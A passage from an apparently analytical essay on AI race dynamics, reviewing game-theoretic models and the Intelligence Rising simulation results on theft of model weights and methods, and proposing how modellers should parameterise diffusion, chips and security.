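In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company's capability comes only from its own past development. The leader may pause when its technology gets too far ahead of safety research, while a follower continues at full speed. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new AI models for a while, because a company can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A spy would shorten that delay just by reporting how capable the hidden model was. This takes much less expertise than copying the model, so espionage could affect a race even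 if the thief could use none of the technology.

Between 2020 and 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI in which teams play governments and technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Late in the game, one alliance often led in hacking and the other in AI research, much as the less productive side spends more on guns in an appropriation model.

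The game's rules made theft attractive. On each turn, a team chose up to two policy actions, such as a hacking operation, and separately decided how to use its AI research capacity. Theft took the place of another policy action but used none of the team's research capacity. Stolen technology also seems to have worked immediately, since a theft resolved on the final turn could still change the race. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI together.

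Each turn represented about two years, so the game wasn't absurdly generous to teams that stole early, but a team that stole on the last turn had no time to absorb anything. The game couldn't show what a state without researchers would do with stolen AI, because the designers had found in early trials that teams without access to advanced AI research had few useful actions and little effect on the outcome. The frequency of theft shows that well-informed players steal when the rules reward it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game, ran it and wrote up the results, and they acknowledge that they may have steered the stories it produced.

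### Building a better model

A modeller should give weights and methods separate values of δ. Suppose δ is 0.1 for running stolen weights and 0.9 for using stolen methods. By the earlier formula, a thief that starts with a tenth of what its rival knows gains 64% of the rival's knowledge from weights and about 1% from methods. A single value of 0.5 would put both gains at 14%, which is far too low for weights and far too high for methods. These values are guesses, so the modeller should try a range.

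Theft of methods and theft of weights also need different timing. Methods can leak a little every month, as in Gan's equation, but the leak should be multiplied by the thief's own research, r. Theft of weights should be a single event that succeeds with probability s/(s+d), after which the stolen model becomes more outdated until the next theft. If stolen models can do AI research, a successful theft should also raise the thief's r, which would make stolen methods easier to use.

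Chips should limit what either kind of theft can do. In Gan, the leader divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research. The model also needs to give the thief a limited supply of chips, to divide between running stolen models and building its own.

Theft effort and research should be modelled as competing for money only if the same organisation pays for both, because a shared budget can reverse the effect of better security on the thief's research.

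A modeller should run the model twice, once with research and theft added together and once with them multiplied, and report which conclusions hold in both versions. In the simple version of Gan's model, the benefit of halving diffusion holds fully, but the comparison between better security and tighter limits on chips does not. A government that can afford only one of those two policies would need to know which version is closer to the truth.
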